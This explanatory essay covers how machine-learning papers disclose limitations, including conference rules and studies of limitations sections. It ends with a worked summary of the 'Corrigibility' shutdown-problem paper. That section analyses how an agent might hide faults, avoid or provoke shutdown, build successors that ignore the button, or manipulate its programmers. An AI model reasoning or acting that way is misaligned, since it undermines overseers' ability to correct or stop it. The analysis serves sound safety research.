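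People stopped using ghost grads because of better methods and new measurements. Anthropic had a training process that left hardly any dead features, Google DeepMind had results that favoured its existing default, and the SAELens maintainers were clearing out old settings. None of them gave the January note's preliminary status as a reason. The clearest case of a later work passing on doubts about ghost grads also relies on test results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a survey from May 2024, describes the method and adds that recent results "have found this approach suboptimal", citing Rajamanoharan's experiments and Anthropic's April note. Its readers had a current assessment within two months of the change of view.

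In January 2025 Anthropic published another method in the same series, a new way to train a type of autoencoder called JumpReLU. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the community "basically shrugged and ignored it", apparently because the post had no sample code, benchmarks or theoretical justification. Most people also had an alternative that was easier to train. Researchers took up ghost grads even though they had to write their own code for it too, and several got it wrong. It addressed dead features, which in early 2024 were what Rajamanoharan called a major open problem, and the usual remedy was slow.

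## What do machine-learning venues require authors to disclose?

Anthropic's notice on its lab-meeting notes and the headers on forum posts are voluntary, but conferences can refuse to review a paper that lacks the required disclosures. NeurIPS and the ACL conferences (the main meetings in natural language processing, including ACL and EMNLP) both refuse such papers. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that the ACL conferences share, requires a section titled "Limitations". NeurIPS requires a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed limitations, and only encourages a separate section.

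| | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| What must authors provide? | A completed checklist that includes a question about limitations | A section titled "Limitations" and a completed checklist |
| Does it use up the page limit? | The checklist and appendices don't. Limitations discussed in the main text count towards its nine pages. | No. The limits of eight pages for long papers and four for short ones exclude the section. |
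| What if it is missing? | NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if it has no checklist. Answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. | The service rejects submissions without review if they systematically leave relevant checklist questions without a section reference or a justification. |
| What do organisers tell reviewers? | Use the checklist as one factor, and reward authors for being open about limitations. | Use the checklist as one factor. |

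The ACL rule gives authors extra space for limitations, so they don't have to cut a result to make room for them. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, allows eight pages for the main paper in 2026 and unlimited space for references, appendices and an impact statement. Because a limitations section isn't exempt, authors must either fit it into the eight pages, where they might have to cut a result, or put it in an appendix.

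The ACL rules aren't entirely consistent. In its checklist guidance, ACL Rolling Review tells authors that they don't need a separate section for each question and that limitations, for instance, could go in the conclusion. An author who followed only that advice would break the formatting rule, which requires a separate limitations section. A few accepted papers have lacked one.

### From social impact to limitations

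NeurIPS began its disclosure requirements in 2020 with a broader-impact statement about the possible good and bad effects of the research on society. Authors had to include it in the final version of every accepted paper. The statement did not have to mark the research as provisional or flawed. Researchers working on facial recognition, for example, could warn about surveillance without admitting any weakness in their results. Some authors mentioned limitations there anyway, and Smith and colleagues later used an analysis of the 2020 statements to help compile their list of common limitations in machine learning.

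A year later, the conference's programme chairs replaced the separate statement with the checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over how to discuss it. The chairs built on the impact statement and a 2019 reproducibility checklist, and included the question "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" They put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions early rather than just before the deadline.

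In 2021, NeurIPS didn't require authors to explain their checklist answers, and they could leave the checklist out of the published version if their paper was accepted. Explanations were still optional in 2022. By 2026, NeurIPS was asking for one or two sentences after every answer and publishing the final checklist with the paper, so people who want to build on the work can now read answers that only reviewers might have seen before.

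The ACL conferences went further by requiring a limitations section. In June 2022, Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine-learning venue that did so, but EMNLP introduced the requirement later that year and ACL followed in 2023. According to Thaeprasit and colleagues, ACL Rolling Review adopted it in December 2023, which extended it to all the main ACL conferences. The service also has its own checklist, and it announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that authors' answers would become public too.

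Few journals in other sciences had been as strict as the ACL conferences about disclosing limitations. Smith and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which only one of the 25 most-cited scientific journals encouraged authors to discuss limitations. Some biomedical publications are stricter, however, and ask authors to state limitations in the abstract.

### What NeurIPS asks about limitations

The current question is "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A". "N/A" means the paper has no limitations, and "no" means it has some but the authors haven't discussed them. Few authors would want to publish either answer, so readers learn very little from a "yes" alone, and the question's value depends on what authors write in the paper to justify that answer.

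NeurIPS advises authors to point out any strong assumptions, say how well the results hold up when an assumption is false, and consider how this might happen in practice and what would follow. One of its examples is the assumption that data points are independent. Suppose a team tests an image classifier on 1,000 video frames and calculates its margin of error as if each frame were a separate piece of evidence. If the frames come in groups of ten that are almost identical, the team has only about 100 pieces of evidence, and the true margin of error is about three times as wide as the one in the paper (√10 ≈ 3.2). If the team discloses only that it "assumed independence", readers have to work out the effect themselves.

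Authors who follow this advice would also separate known failures from untested cases, which "we consider only ..." doesn't do on its own. The lie-detector team could write that it assumes developers haven't trained the model to evade the detector, and that the detector catches almost nothing if they have. The team could also say it doesn't know how many lies the detector would catch on medical questions.

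The rest of the advice covers scope, such as testing on only a few datasets, and conditions that affect performance, such as poor lighting for facial recognition. Authors should also discuss how the method's computing needs grow with the amount of data and, where relevant, problems of privacy and fairness. The advice on limitations doesn't cover how confident the authors are in their explanation of a result, or which experiments they still plan to run. The NeurIPS template's preprint setting puts the words "Preprint. Work in progress." in the footer even if the work is complete, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about whether a paper is unfinished.

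Another question on the checklist, about whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, may help later readers more. NeurIPS tells authors to state important assumptions and limitations alongside those claims, and warns that reviewers won't look kindly on a "no". Someone who reads only the first page of a paper should therefore learn about its most important limitations, but would probably miss a section at the end.

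A "yes" on the checklist can guarantee little. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to review papers and give higher ratings to those that would later attract more citations. They answer "yes" on limitations and say that they discuss, among other things, how noisy citation counts are as a measure of impact. But they refer readers mainly to Section H, an appendix, and NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read appendices.

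The answer about error bars reveals a limitation that matters at least as much to anyone building on the model. Rasool and colleagues answer "yes" here too, because some of their charts have error bars, but they explain that the main results are single estimates and that they didn't repeat the full training with different random starting points because of the cost. A reader therefore can't tell how much the headline figures would change if someone trained the model again. NeurIPS says a "yes" requires error bars or similar information at least for the experiments behind the main claims, so this answer looks generous.

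### Do reviewers punish honesty?

NeurIPS keeps its promise to tell reviewers not to penalise honesty. In its 2026 handbook, it twice tells them that they should generally reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations. It gives the same instruction to reviewers for its separate track on evaluations and datasets.

The review form makes this hard to do. Reviewers give numerical scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score. For limitations there is only a text box, where reviewers write "yes" if the authors have dealt with them adequately or suggest improvements if not. A reviewer who wants to reward openness therefore has to use the scores. Quality is the obvious one, because NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether authors are honest about the strengths and weaknesses of their work. But reviewers must also consider whether the work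 is complete or still in progress. If the lie-detector team admits that it has run only one of four planned tests, it could lose more for incompleteness than it gains for honesty. The scale for the overall score also gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a paper.

Lowering a paper's score over a limitation the team disclosed may be fair. A reviewer who does so because the team tested only two small models is penalising narrow testing, and might have done the same without the disclosure. Reviewers penalise honesty only if the same paper would have scored higher without the admission.

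The checklist's warning that hiding a limitation may backfire deters authors only if reviewers are likely enough to discover it. Suppose that admitting a limitation raises the chance of rejection by 5 percentage points, while getting caught hiding it raises the chance by 20. If a reviewer notices with probability p, hiding the limitation raises the chance of rejection by 20 × p points on average. That is less than 5 whenever p is below 25 percent, so an author who cares only about acceptance should hide any limitation below that threshold. Reviewers can easily see that a team tested two small models, but they usually can't see that it also tried six other datasets, got poor results and left them out, which someone building on the work would want to know. The threat of discovery is weak for limitations like this, so authors need to trust that reviewers will follow the instruction.

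Many authors fear that disclosing limitations will get their papers rejected. Smith and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers, chosen partly because all of them had reviewed papers as well as written them, so their fear probably has some basis in how reviewing works. One said that authors could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another had left out limitations that could have harmful effects on society, because other machine-learning papers don't mention such things. A third said that reviewers value general methods, which encourages authors to exaggerate how general theirs are "even if it isn't necessarily true".

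The interviews may understate researchers' reluctance to discuss limitations, because Smith and colleagues recruited through social media and suspect that their participants were more open about limitations than most researchers. On the other hand, the study appeared only about a year after NeurIPS announced its checklist, and reviewers may have changed their habits since. Smith and colleagues also cite work describing a similar reluctance in biomedicine and management. All of this is evidence of how authors expect reviewers to react, and those expectations could be wrong.

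A conference could test its instruction by giving some reviewers a paper with its full limitations section, giving others the same paper with a serious limitation deleted from that section, and comparing the scores. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, although the one it planned for 2026 is about reviewers' use of language models.

An easier test would use existing reviews to check how often reviewers' objections repeat a limitation that the authors had admitted. But some of those reviewers would have noticed the problem anyway. NeurIPS publishes reviews of all accepted papers but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so any papers rejected because of an honest admission are the most likely to be missing from the public record. The dataset behind *ReviewGuard* could help because it includes 10,253 rejected papers. It combines the text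 of 20,861 submissions to NeurIPS, ICLR and other venues with the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed. Rasool and colleagues used it to study citations and planned to release it in full if their paper was accepted.

In 2026, NeurIPS lets authors submit papers that are mainly about a failure as "Negative Results", without offering a solution to the problem they describe. The result must be surprising, change how researchers approach an important question, and come with a deeper analysis, so a team that can't explain why a reasonable idea failed will struggle to publish there. Another category, "Concept & Feasibility", is for ambitious ideas with preliminary results, but authors still have to support their claims strongly. NeurIPS contrasts these papers with workshop submissions, where ideas can be partly supported or still in progress.

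### A worksheet for finding limitations

Even authors willing to be honest may not know what to disclose. Junior researchers found limitations especially hard to recognise. Few published papers discussed limitations, so these researchers had to learn from their supervisors over several years. Two said their supervisors had told them they were listing too many. More experienced researchers were generally confident, but two who said they had no difficulty recognising limitations could define them only in narrow terms, such as a lack of generalisability or robustness.

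Page limits made it worse, because authors had to choose which limitations to include and had no agreed way to rank them. One participant's colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity. Another could have written two more pages about how poorly their dataset represented different cultures, but thought this would waste machine-learning researchers' time. The ACL rule would have given this author the space, but researchers might still not have thought the discussion was worth reading.

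Smith and colleagues designed a worksheet, also called REAL ML, to help with these practical difficulties. It takes at least an hour and 45 minutes and has four steps:

1. Authors spend about 15 minutes thinking about where limitations might have come from. The possible sources are constraints such as time or money, unexpected problems such as failed experiments, and the team's own decisions.
2. They spend about 30 minutes listing every limitation they can think of, with its source and type. There are seven types, including whether the results apply in other settings, whether small changes to the assumptions would alter them, and whether other researchers could reproduce the study.
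3. They spend at least ten minutes on each limitation, considering what they could have done instead and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and the people affected would need to know.
4. They spend about 25 minutes turning these notes into a draft for the paper.

Smith and colleagues disagreed about whether authors should start with the sources or the types. When participants started with the types, they stuck too closely to the examples on the list. Thinking first about their own decisions helped them come up with more ideas.

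One of the worksheet's examples is a study in which paid online workers labelled comments on a social media platform as toxic or not. The labels are subjective and may not match the opinions of the platform's users. This limitation comes from a decision by the research team and affects generalisability. The team could have asked the platform's users to label the comments, or given the workers more detailed instructions. In the last column, the team states that its claims are specific to these workers' views of toxicity and may not hold for other groups. Many limitations sections would say only that the labels are subjective, which doesn't tell a later researcher what to do. A researcher who reads the completed row knows to collect new labels before using the classifier on another community.

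There is little evidence that the worksheet helps. Four researchers used a near-final version on papers they were preparing to submit, and all four felt better prepared to write about limitations. But they came from the designers' own institutions or worked closely with the designers, and Smith and colleagues say a larger study is needed. The worksheet also offers authors who fear rejection little beyond the 2021 NeurIPS checklist's argument that reviewers may find the limitation anyway. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan helped write both, and she and her worksheet co-authors acknowledge that a tool can't change what reviewers value. Some participants suggested giving reviewers a version of the worksheet so that they would judge limitations more consistently.

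Authors complete the worksheet while writing the paper, which is usually too late to change the experiments. Several participants wanted something similar to use earlier in a project. They said they would have taken the research in a different direction or made different decisions if they had thought through the limitations sooner.

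## What do authors write when a limitations section is compulsory?

Authors at ACL and EMNLP have written more than 15,000 limitations sections since the rule requiring them took effect in late 2022. Thaeprasit and colleagues analysed 16,067 sections, including nearly all of those from before 2026 and the few that authors had written voluntarily since 2020. Almost everyone now obeys the rule. The typical section is about 140 words long, and authors use it most often to say what they didn't test.

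### How a language model read 16,000 sections

Thaeprasit and colleagues used *coding*, a social-science method in which readers label each passage of a text with a code and then count the codes. They began with 18 codes for kinds of limitation, such as "Scope Limitation" and "Data Scarcity", and seven for other content, such as plans for future work. One language model split each section into short units of meaning. Another assigned codes to the units and proposed new codes where none fitted. The researchers reviewed these proposals after each of four rounds, working forward from the oldest papers, and ended up with 40 limitation codes and ten others.

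To check the model, two or three of the researchers independently coded the sections of 150 papers by hand and then settled their disagreements. Judged against their agreed answers, a little over 80 percent of the model's codes were right, and it found a little over 80 percent of the codes it should have found. Together these rates give an F1 score of 0.801. Before the researchers discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.644 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Counting the model as an extra coder gave 0.647, so it differed from the humans about as much as they differed from each other.

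The human coders agreed well on future work (0.822) and high computing requirements (0.817), and fairly well on scope (0.637). Their agreement was only 0.341 on "Methodological Constraints", the second most common limitation, so any trend in that code should be read with caution.

The data also cover only accepted papers, and only what their authors wrote in a separate limitations section. Thaeprasit and colleagues point out that they captured "what is said rather than what is true".

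### Three limitations in 140 words

Before the rule, fewer than 10 percent of papers had a limitations section. The share was 97.8 percent at EMNLP 2022 and had reached 100 percent by EMNLP 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues checked the apparent exceptions by hand and found that 95 of the 15,944 papers the two conferences accepted under the rule up to 2025 lacked the section. Of those 95, 50 discussed their limitations elsewhere in the paper.

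The sections got shorter when they became compulsory. The median length was 191 words at ACL 2021 and 171.5 at ACL 2022, but 138 at EMNLP 2022, and it has stayed between 138 and 150 words since. Authors now mention more kinds of limitation, with the average per paper rising from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025. That leaves roughly 50 words for each kind, including anything the author adds about future plans. An author can state a limitation and one consequence in 50 words, but can't also discuss the alternatives and the needs of different readers, which the REAL ML worksheet recommends covering.

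The rule may have had little to do with the growing variety of limitations. Authors who wrote a section voluntarily for ACL 2022 already mentioned 2.47 kinds on average, and those who wrote the first compulsory sections a few months later mentioned 2.49. The average then rose to 2.89 at ACL 2023 and has hardly changed since.

Some of that jump may come from the coding method. The researchers added 22 of their 25 new codes after the first round, which covered 2020 to 2022, so the model had a longer list of codes for later papers. It could propose new codes in the first round too, but in the hand-coded test it labelled only 61 percent of the new kinds of limitation as new and put another 35 percent under an existing code. An early paper with two unusual limitations could therefore have received one code where a later paper with the same limitations received two.

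### From method to scope

The biggest change is in which limitations authors report. About 30 percent of limitations sections mentioned a limit of scope in 2020, and over 65 percent did by 2025. Mentions of methodological constraints peaked in 2021 and then declined sharply. Limits of scope became the more common of the two almost exactly at EMNLP 2022, when limitations sections became compulsory.

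Authors who have to write something may choose the least embarrassing limitation. "We tested only English" is less damaging to a method than "our method depends on an assumption that is often false". Thaeprasit and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because researchers were adopting large language models over the same period, and this could have produced the same trend. A team that uses existing models can test only a few of the many available, and the largest ones may be too expensive.

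The details fit that explanation. The fastest-growing kind of scope limitation concerned which models a team had tested. It appeared in 1.3 percent of sections in 2020, 11 percent in 2022 and 17.5 percent in 2025. In one typical example, a team used only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters because it lacked computing power. Statements about which languages a study covered rose from none in 2020 to 13.1 percent in 2022 and then levelled off. Thaeprasit and colleagues think the rise probably reflects both growing concern about the field's focus on English and calls for authors to name the languages they study.

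The study's early and late papers are also hard to compare. Judging by its percentages, only about 77 papers had a limitations section in 2020 and 88 in 2021, compared with all 6,300 in 2025. The early authors chose to write one, so they may have cared more about limitations than most researchers or had an unusual problem to report. Once everyone had to write a section, the average could change even if no individual author's habits did. Comparing these papers with those from a conference that had no such rule over the same years would help to separate the effect of the rule from that of language models.

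Authors in different areas of the field report much the same limitations. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas on each of the 40 limitation codes, and only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed significantly from the average for the field. Among the exceptions, papers on interpretability mentioned a lack of interpretability 3.3 times as often as expected and gaps in theory 2.8 times as often. The similarity could mean that most teams face the same constraints, or that they copy each other's phrases. Many codes are also too rare for a difference between areas to show up.

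Funding seems to have a small effect on which limitations papers mention. Among papers whose authors all worked for large companies, 56.6 percent mentioned a limit of scope, compared with 63.6 percent of papers with no large-company authors. This was the only significant difference between the two groups. Richer teams may be able to test more models, although both groups were about equally likely to mention that their method needs a lot of computing power.

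Medical researchers admit limits of scope about as often. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* reviewed 533 clinical studies in four leading journals. The share acknowledging that their results might not apply to other people or settings ranged from 55 percent in the *Lancet* to 69 percent in *JAMA*. So a high rate of scope statements doesn't by itself suggest that authors are avoiding mention of more serious flaws.

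### How authors soften a limitation

Authors often follow a limitation with something more reassuring. When the next statement wasn't another limitation, it was about future work 40.2 percent of the time. Thaeprasit and colleagues shuffled the statements within each paper 2,000 times to estimate how often this would happen by chance, and got 32.8 percent. Reasons why the limitation was unavoidable also followed more often than expected, at 19.7 percent against 17 percent. The researchers call this pattern a "Soft Landing".

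Some authors soften a limitation about poor performance by reporting strong results first. Strong results came immediately before 23.3 percent of these limitations, compared with the 9.1 percent expected by chance.

These differences are real but mostly modest, and the order of the statements doesn't reveal the authors' motives. Mentioning a problem and then a possible solution is an ordinary way to write, and Thaeprasit and colleagues do it in their own limitations section. They acknowledge that their model read only the limitations section of each paper, then add that "the remaining performance gap could likely be narrowed" with more context. The limitation comes first and is clear, so the suggested solution doesn't hide it from readers.

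Other authors follow a limitation by saying what they did about it, which is more useful to someone building on the work. They did this most often after admitting data leakage, where test material may have been in a model's training data. In those cases, the next statement described an attempt to address the problem 24.1 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Softening does more harm when the plan replaces the limitation. In 2025, the model found no explicit limitation at all in the sections of 90 papers, or 1.4 percent. When the researchers read these, they found sections in which the limitation appeared only as a proposal, along the lines of "Expanding beyond A and B remains an area for future exploration". The lie-detector team might write:

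> Extending the detector beyond trivia questions remains an area for future exploration.

A version that a builder could use would be:

> We tested the detector only on English trivia questions, so the 90 percent figure may not hold for medical ones. Before using it on medical answers, we recommend first measuring how many lies it catches on a set where the lies are already known.

The first version would be equally true if the team had already tried medical questions and the detector had missed half the lies.

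A closer reading of a small sample found plans and limitations mixed together in far more than 1.4 percent of papers. In *LimGen*, Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) examined 60 papers from the first two years of the rule and asked whether each limitations section described a real constraint or a direction for future research. In 32 papers it did both, and the other 28 split almost evenly between only constraints and only future research. Both studies can be right, because most authors may include at least one genuine limitation among their plans, which is enough to keep a paper out of Thaeprasit and colleagues' 90.

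The same reading contains some of the best evidence that the sections are worth having. Faizullah and colleagues also asked whether a reader could have worked out the limitations from the rest of the paper, and answered yes for 12 of the 60, partly for 35 and no for 13. Most authors were therefore disclosing something that a careful reader might have missed. The limitations were fully relevant to the paper in 37 cases and irrelevant in three.

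### What reviewers find

Reviewers usually list more problems than authors do. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) matched 2,802 NeurIPS papers with their public reviews and used a language model to extract the limitations from both. On average, the model found eight in a paper and ten in its reviews. The gap was wider in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026), which used a second dataset of 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023. It counted six or seven limitations in the text of each paper and another ten to twelve in its reviews.

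Both papers treat underreporting by authors as a serious problem, but these counts are weak evidence of it. The review figures combine comments from several people, who together would probably think of more problems than one team. Reviewers also raise complaints that the authors dispute or fix before publication. The software searched for authors' limitations only in a dedicated section or after the word "limitation", so it could miss a caveat in the middle of the results.

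The overlap between the two lists would be more informative. In the second dataset, a language model merged the lists and removed duplicates, which left 51,300 limitations, or 19 per paper. That is about the sum of the seven from authors and the 12 from reviewers. If those two figures include everything the model found before merging, authors and reviewers hardly ever mentioned the same problem, or the model may have failed to recognise the same problem in different words. Either way, anyone planning to build on a NeurIPS paper should read its reviews as well as its limitations section.

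### Medicine has more gaps

Researchers in medicine have studied how often authors leave out limitations altogether. Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues read 300 papers from 30 journals (*All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, 2013). Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet used software to compare 446 reports of randomised trials before and after peer review (*Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, 2019). Lan, Cheng and colleagues ran a language model over almost 12,000 trial reports (*Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, 2024).

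| Study | Papers | Share with no stated limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ter Riet and colleagues | Biomedical papers published in 2007 | 27% |
| Keserlioglu and colleagues | Trial reports published in 2015 | 45% as submitted, 33% as published |
| Lan and colleagues | Trial reports published from 2011 to 2020 | 10% |
| Thaeprasit and colleagues | ACL and EMNLP papers published in 2025 | 1.4% |

The 10 percent figure is probably too low. When Lan and colleagues checked a sample of the sentences their model had identified as limitations, 18 percent weren't, and one such mistake is enough to make a paper appear to admit a limitation. Even so, all the medical figures are much higher than the one for ACL and EMNLP. The main reporting guideline for trials recommends discussing limitations, but a recommendation is easier to ignore than a formatting rule that can get a paper rejected.

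Some of these authors knew about problems that they didn't mention. Keserlioglu and colleagues cite a survey in which Richard Horton questioned the researchers behind ten *Lancet* papers. When he asked them directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that weren't in the published papers.

Peer review adds some of the missing limitations. In the trial reports, the average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.48 in the submitted manuscript to 3.87 in the published version. Of the 202 manuscripts that mentioned no limitations, 63 had at least one by publication, while eight manuscripts that had mentioned some were published with none. The reviewers and editors of these papers seem to have encouraged disclosure, which should reassure authors who fear being penalized for it. But every paper in the sample was eventually published, so the study can't show whether disclosing limitations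 got other papers rejected. The increase is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.62 sentences, with a margin of error that included zero, after the researchers adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' English.

Authors in the two fields admit a similar number of limitations. In ter Riet and colleagues' sample, those who mentioned any gave a median of three. Authors at EMNLP 2025 gave an average of three kinds, and one researcher interviewed by Smith and colleagues usually stopped at three or four. The studies count in different ways, but the real number of serious limitations is unlikely to be so consistent. Authors may instead share a sense of how many they should admit.

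Admitting a limitation also didn't make authors more cautious elsewhere in the paper. Keserlioglu and colleagues counted hedges such as "may" and "suggest" in discussion sections and found 2.06 per 100 words before peer review and 2.13 after. In two papers they examined closely, reviewers had asked for some claims to be more cautious and others less speculative. Such requests may cancel each other out.

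ter Riet and colleagues looked at the conclusions directly. Of the 219 papers that acknowledged a limitation, 183 didn't temper their conclusions because of it, and only 16 of all 300 papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract. People who read only the abstract or conclusion of these papers would usually have seen the claims at full strength. Thaeprasit and colleagues coded only the limitations sections, so their results can't show whether authors at ACL and EMNLP do any better.

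## What does a published analysis of a known failure contain?

A known-failure analysis presents the failure as a main result, whereas a limitations section usually qualifies a result that the authors still recommend. The analysis therefore has to describe the failure exactly enough for other people to check. *Corrigibility*, which Soares and colleagues presented at a workshop in January 2015, is a good example because readers can reproduce the main failures it describes with simple arithmetic.

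Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, wrote "Corrigibility" with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper defines a *corrigible* AI system as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. Such a system also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

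The authors expect capable agents to lack these properties by default. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, by continuing to run, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. An agent capable enough to act on that reason might disable its shutdown button, mislead the people who could press it, or build other agents that have no button. The paper studies this *shutdown problem*, which the authors treat as a miniature version of corrigibility.

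### The model and the five desiderata

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action.
2. The programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

The agent maximizes expected utility. A utility function gives every possible course of events a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal utility function, N, is their first attempt to specify what they want. They want a shutdown button because N may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function, S, rewards the agent for shutting down.

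The task is to combine N and S into a single function that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to make sure that any agents it builds, including its own successors, also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes N.

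### Why a fixed reward fails

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that reward is hard to choose.

Suppose the agent can act honestly, which is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. It can also hide a fault from the programmers. This takes some effort, so it is worth only 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. If the shutdown reward is 0, the agent expects:

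- honest action: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- manipulative action: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

It therefore hides the fault. With a reward of r, the total is 8.1 + 0.1r for the manipulative action and 5 + 0.5r for the alternative, so the manipulative action scores higher whenever r is below 7.75. Theorem 1 generalizes this by showing that the agent prefers any manipulative action of this kind when the reward is low enough.

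A reward that is too high causes the opposite problem. Suppose a third action is also worth 9 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The agent then expects 0.9 + 0.9r, which exceeds the honest total whenever r is above 10.25. Theorem 2 generalizes this case. Soares and colleagues consider the problem potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

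In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would keep the agent honest. The authors point out that the programmers can remove both incentives by setting the reward equal to the most the agent could get without a press, here 10. The less the agent loses by manipulating, the closer the reward has to be to that number. If both manipulative actions were worth 9.9, the safe range would be only 9.775 to 10.025.

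So a fixed reward can work in a world this simple. In a more realistic world, the programmers may not know the right reward when they build the agent, and the right reward can change afterwards. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If its honest action is now worth 50 and its manipulative one 49, a reward of 10 gives totals of 30 and 45.1, and the agent hides faults again. An agent whose prospects get worse would start trying to get itself shut down.

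### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010) had already suggested a way to adjust the reward automatically. In *Utility indifference*, he imagined an AI that we could blow up if it turned against us. An AI with its own goals would have good reason to seize the detonator, unless it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. He proposed using a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, to set off the explosives. For each history leading up to the event, a correction would make the AI's average utility the same whether or not the event occurred. The programmers would need access to the AI's utility function, but they wouldn't need to understand it.

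Soares and colleagues adapted this idea to the shutdown button. If someone presses it, the agent gets S plus a correction, f, that depends on its first action, a. The aim is for the agent to expect the same utility with a press as without one:

E[S | press, a] + f(a) = E[N | no press, a]

Here, E[N | no press, a] means the normal utility the agent expects after action a, supposing that nobody presses the button. Rearranging gives the correction:

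f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first term is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty that cancels any gain the agent expects from shutdown, so it has no reason to cause a press.

The definition isn't circular, even though the value of S depends on what the agent does after a press, and that depends on a utility function that includes f. By the time of a press, the first action is in the past, so f adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change which one is best. The agent therefore does whatever S ranks highest after a press (Theorem 3), which meets the first desideratum.

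In the earlier example, suppose S is worth 0 after either action. The correction is then 10 for the honest action and 9 for the manipulative one. The agent expects 10 from honesty and 9 from manipulation whatever the chances of a press, so it acts honestly. If S were worth 3, the corrections would fall to 7 and 6 and the totals would stay the same. By Theorem 4, the agent won't give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press. By Theorem 5, until the agent learns whether there was a press, it behaves exactly like one that maximizes N and believes there won't be a press.

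### Successors that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues next imagine the agent starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly longer.

Suppose the obedient software is worth 99.9 without a press and the disobedient software 100. With a press, S gives 0 if the machines stop safely and −1,000 if they don't. The corrected totals are:

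| | No press | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient software | 99.9 | 0 + (99.9 − 0) = 99.9 |
| Disobedient software | 100 | −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 |

The agent prefers the disobedient software even if it is certain that someone will press the button. The correction cancels the whole penalty for machines that don't stop, so even a penalty of a million would make no difference. By Theorem 6, the agent chooses an action with even a tiny advantage in normal utility, no matter how much worse it is for shutdown. For the same reason, the agent needn't have any incentive to preserve equipment it would use only while shutting down, as *Human Control* (2023) notes.

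Soares and colleagues trace this failure to a conflict between two of their own desiderata: an agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximizer until someone presses the button will always take the extra 0.1, but an agent that cares about obedient successors must sometimes give it up. Armstrong's newer version of indifference, then awaiting publication, avoids this failure, but they report that it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles. They were apparently referring to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015), which presents an indifferent agent with no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values.

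Armstrong's 2010 note ended with a warning about a related problem. He thought that an AI rewriting its own utility function would probably keep the correction, but added that this was "not automatically true" and that maintaining indifference would take great care. The warning doesn't specify what to be careful about, whereas Theorem 6 shows which decisions the agent will get wrong and why a larger penalty won't help.

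### Pressing the button after bad news

The second failure involves a coin toss. Under N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the coin, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the expected utility given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction then makes the pressed case worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

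The agent treats a commitment to shut down after bad news as if it prevented the bad news. It will also remove devices that shut it down after good news. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the button would stay unpressed only on tails. Leaving the arm in place would be worth 0 to the agent, and removing it would be worth 5. The incentive to cause some presses violates the third desideratum, and the incentive to prevent others violates the second.

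The same reasoning leads to wild gambles, though Soares and colleagues admit it may seem harmless with a coin and an arm. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning looks like a certain win to an agent that can arrange its own shutdown in every other case. An agent that can't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers press the button. If it learned that the programmers planned to shut it down after what it considers very good news, it would have an incentive to change the programmers.

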